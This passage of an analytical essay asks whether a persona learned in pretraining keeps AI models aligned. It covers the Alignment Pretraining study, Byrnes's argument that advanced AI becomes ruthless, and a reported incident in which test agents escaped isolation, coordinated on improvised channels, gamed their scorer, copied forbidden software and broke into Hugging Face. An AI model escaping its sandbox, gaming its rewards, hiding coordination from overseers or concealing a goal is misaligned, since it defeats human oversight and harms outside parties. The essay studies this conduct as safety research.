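A character from human writing is also not necessarily a good one. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged the response.

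It is unclear how complete this account is. The network might be a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant, or it might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. Even if the network is neutral, the account doesn't imply that reinforcement learning is safe. If training rewards cheating, the account predicts that the Assistant will become more like someone who cheats.

### Changing what models read about AI

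If pretraining supplies the Assistant's character, then changing the pretraining text about AI should change how the model later behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

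Because the researchers chose the documents, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a resemblance between a finished model and something in its training data. It also fits the persona account, since the models came to act more like the AI systems the documents described. But they may have learned only what AI systems tend to do, and not why a well-behaved one would do it.

The effects persisted through later training but became smaller. No one knows how much would remain after the far heavier reinforcement learning used on a frontier model. In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, a few contrary examples undid much of what the model had learned from the documents. Rewards that regularly conflict with the described character could have a similar effect.

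### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that character to disappear in the systems that matter most. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he points out that nobody founds a company or a new science by acting at random, so a system that can do this must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two explanations of this ability work in practice.

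Byrnes distinguishes imitation of skilled people from what he calls consequentialism, in which a system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do this by any available means, so he considers them ruthless by default. In such a system, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He doesn't consider imitators ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't.

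Byrnes thus agrees with much of the optimists' case. He thinks current language models owe almost all their abilities to pretraining, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence in favour of current models. But he argues that it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because he expects ruthlessness to return whether or not superintelligence is built from language models. If language models keep relying on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If someone finds a way to take language models that far, it will be by adding consequentialism.

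Early humans had no outside teachers, yet over thousands of years their descendants invented writing, science and industry. In his main illustration, Byrnes asks whether millions of language models sealed in a box for a similar length of time would do the same. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so he thinks they would have to select the ideas that worked. After enough rounds of selection, little of what they had learned from people would remain.

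A commenter replied that people also choose ideas by their results, but social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless, and a model that imitates people might learn both. Byrnes answered that language models imitate what a person knows at each stage of learning better than they imitate the learning itself. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

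If Byrnes is right, models trained to imitate people take over the products of human thought but not the process, which would seriously limit the hidden-state argument. However, small agents trained to imitate an experimenter learned to experiment on unfamiliar causal structures. This counts against a strict version of his claim, though running a few well-chosen experiments is a much smaller feat than centuries of science.

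The same commenter also objected that companies now use more reinforcement learning, so the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities may be going out of date. If Byrnes underestimates how much of current models' abilities come from reinforcement learning, his own reasoning implies that these models are already further from safe imitation than he says, which would not help the optimists.

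Someone who accepts the persona account can still reach a similar conclusion. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that the training data contain no examples of a real superintelligent AI. If reinforcement learning made a model superintelligent, it would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude behaves, and its extrapolation might not match what people would want on reflection. The data do include fictional superintelligences, but the writers who invented them had no real one to draw on.

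### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

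METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers.

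Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR reports that they joined because the attack seemed useful to the group's cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that other agents could learn from, and some pressed others to do the same.

A supporter of the persona account could say that the agents were behaving like human characters, since loyalty to a group often leads people to do things they know are wrong. OpenAI, however, had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. In rare cases, agents had found such channels during training, and the training had reinforced their use. Helping peers could be a motive learned from people, a habit that earned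 reward, or both, and we can't tell which from the agents' written reasoning.

The evidence on cheating points more clearly to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs behind the research model and found that cheating of this kind and attempts to probe systems outside the task both increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

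We would expect these trends if the rewards caused the behaviour. They don't prove it, because the models also became more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more opportunities to cheat. OpenAI did not report a comparison run in which cheating earned no reward. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, since that was outside the agreed scope. It also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse much of its transcript data.

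The incident isn't a counterexample to Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, because the agents were not pure imitators and the argument concerns extinction, not hacking, which people do too. It is, however, evidence against relying on pretraining alone to keep a model within human bounds once other training has changed it. These models had learned enough from human writing to describe their own conduct as unethical, but most took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

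In preliminary tests after the incident, when OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software setup of its commercial coding product, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The persona account can explain this, because the instructions describe a more careful assistant, but so can the simpler account that the models follow the instructions they are given. A developer can't use either account to predict what the models will do in a setting that nobody has written instructions for.

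To separate the influence of imitation from that of reinforcement learning, researchers could run the same test on the pretrained model and successive later versions in a secure environment, then repeat the training without rewarding the cheating. The pretrained model might be too weak at the tasks for a fair comparison, but the later versions would still be informative. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, work that METR expects could take weeks or months.

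OpenAI plans to put more material about safe behaviour and model values into pretraining and to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during reinforcement learning. If it makes both changes at once and its models behave better, that result alone won't show whether the improvement came from the pretraining material or the reinforcement learning.
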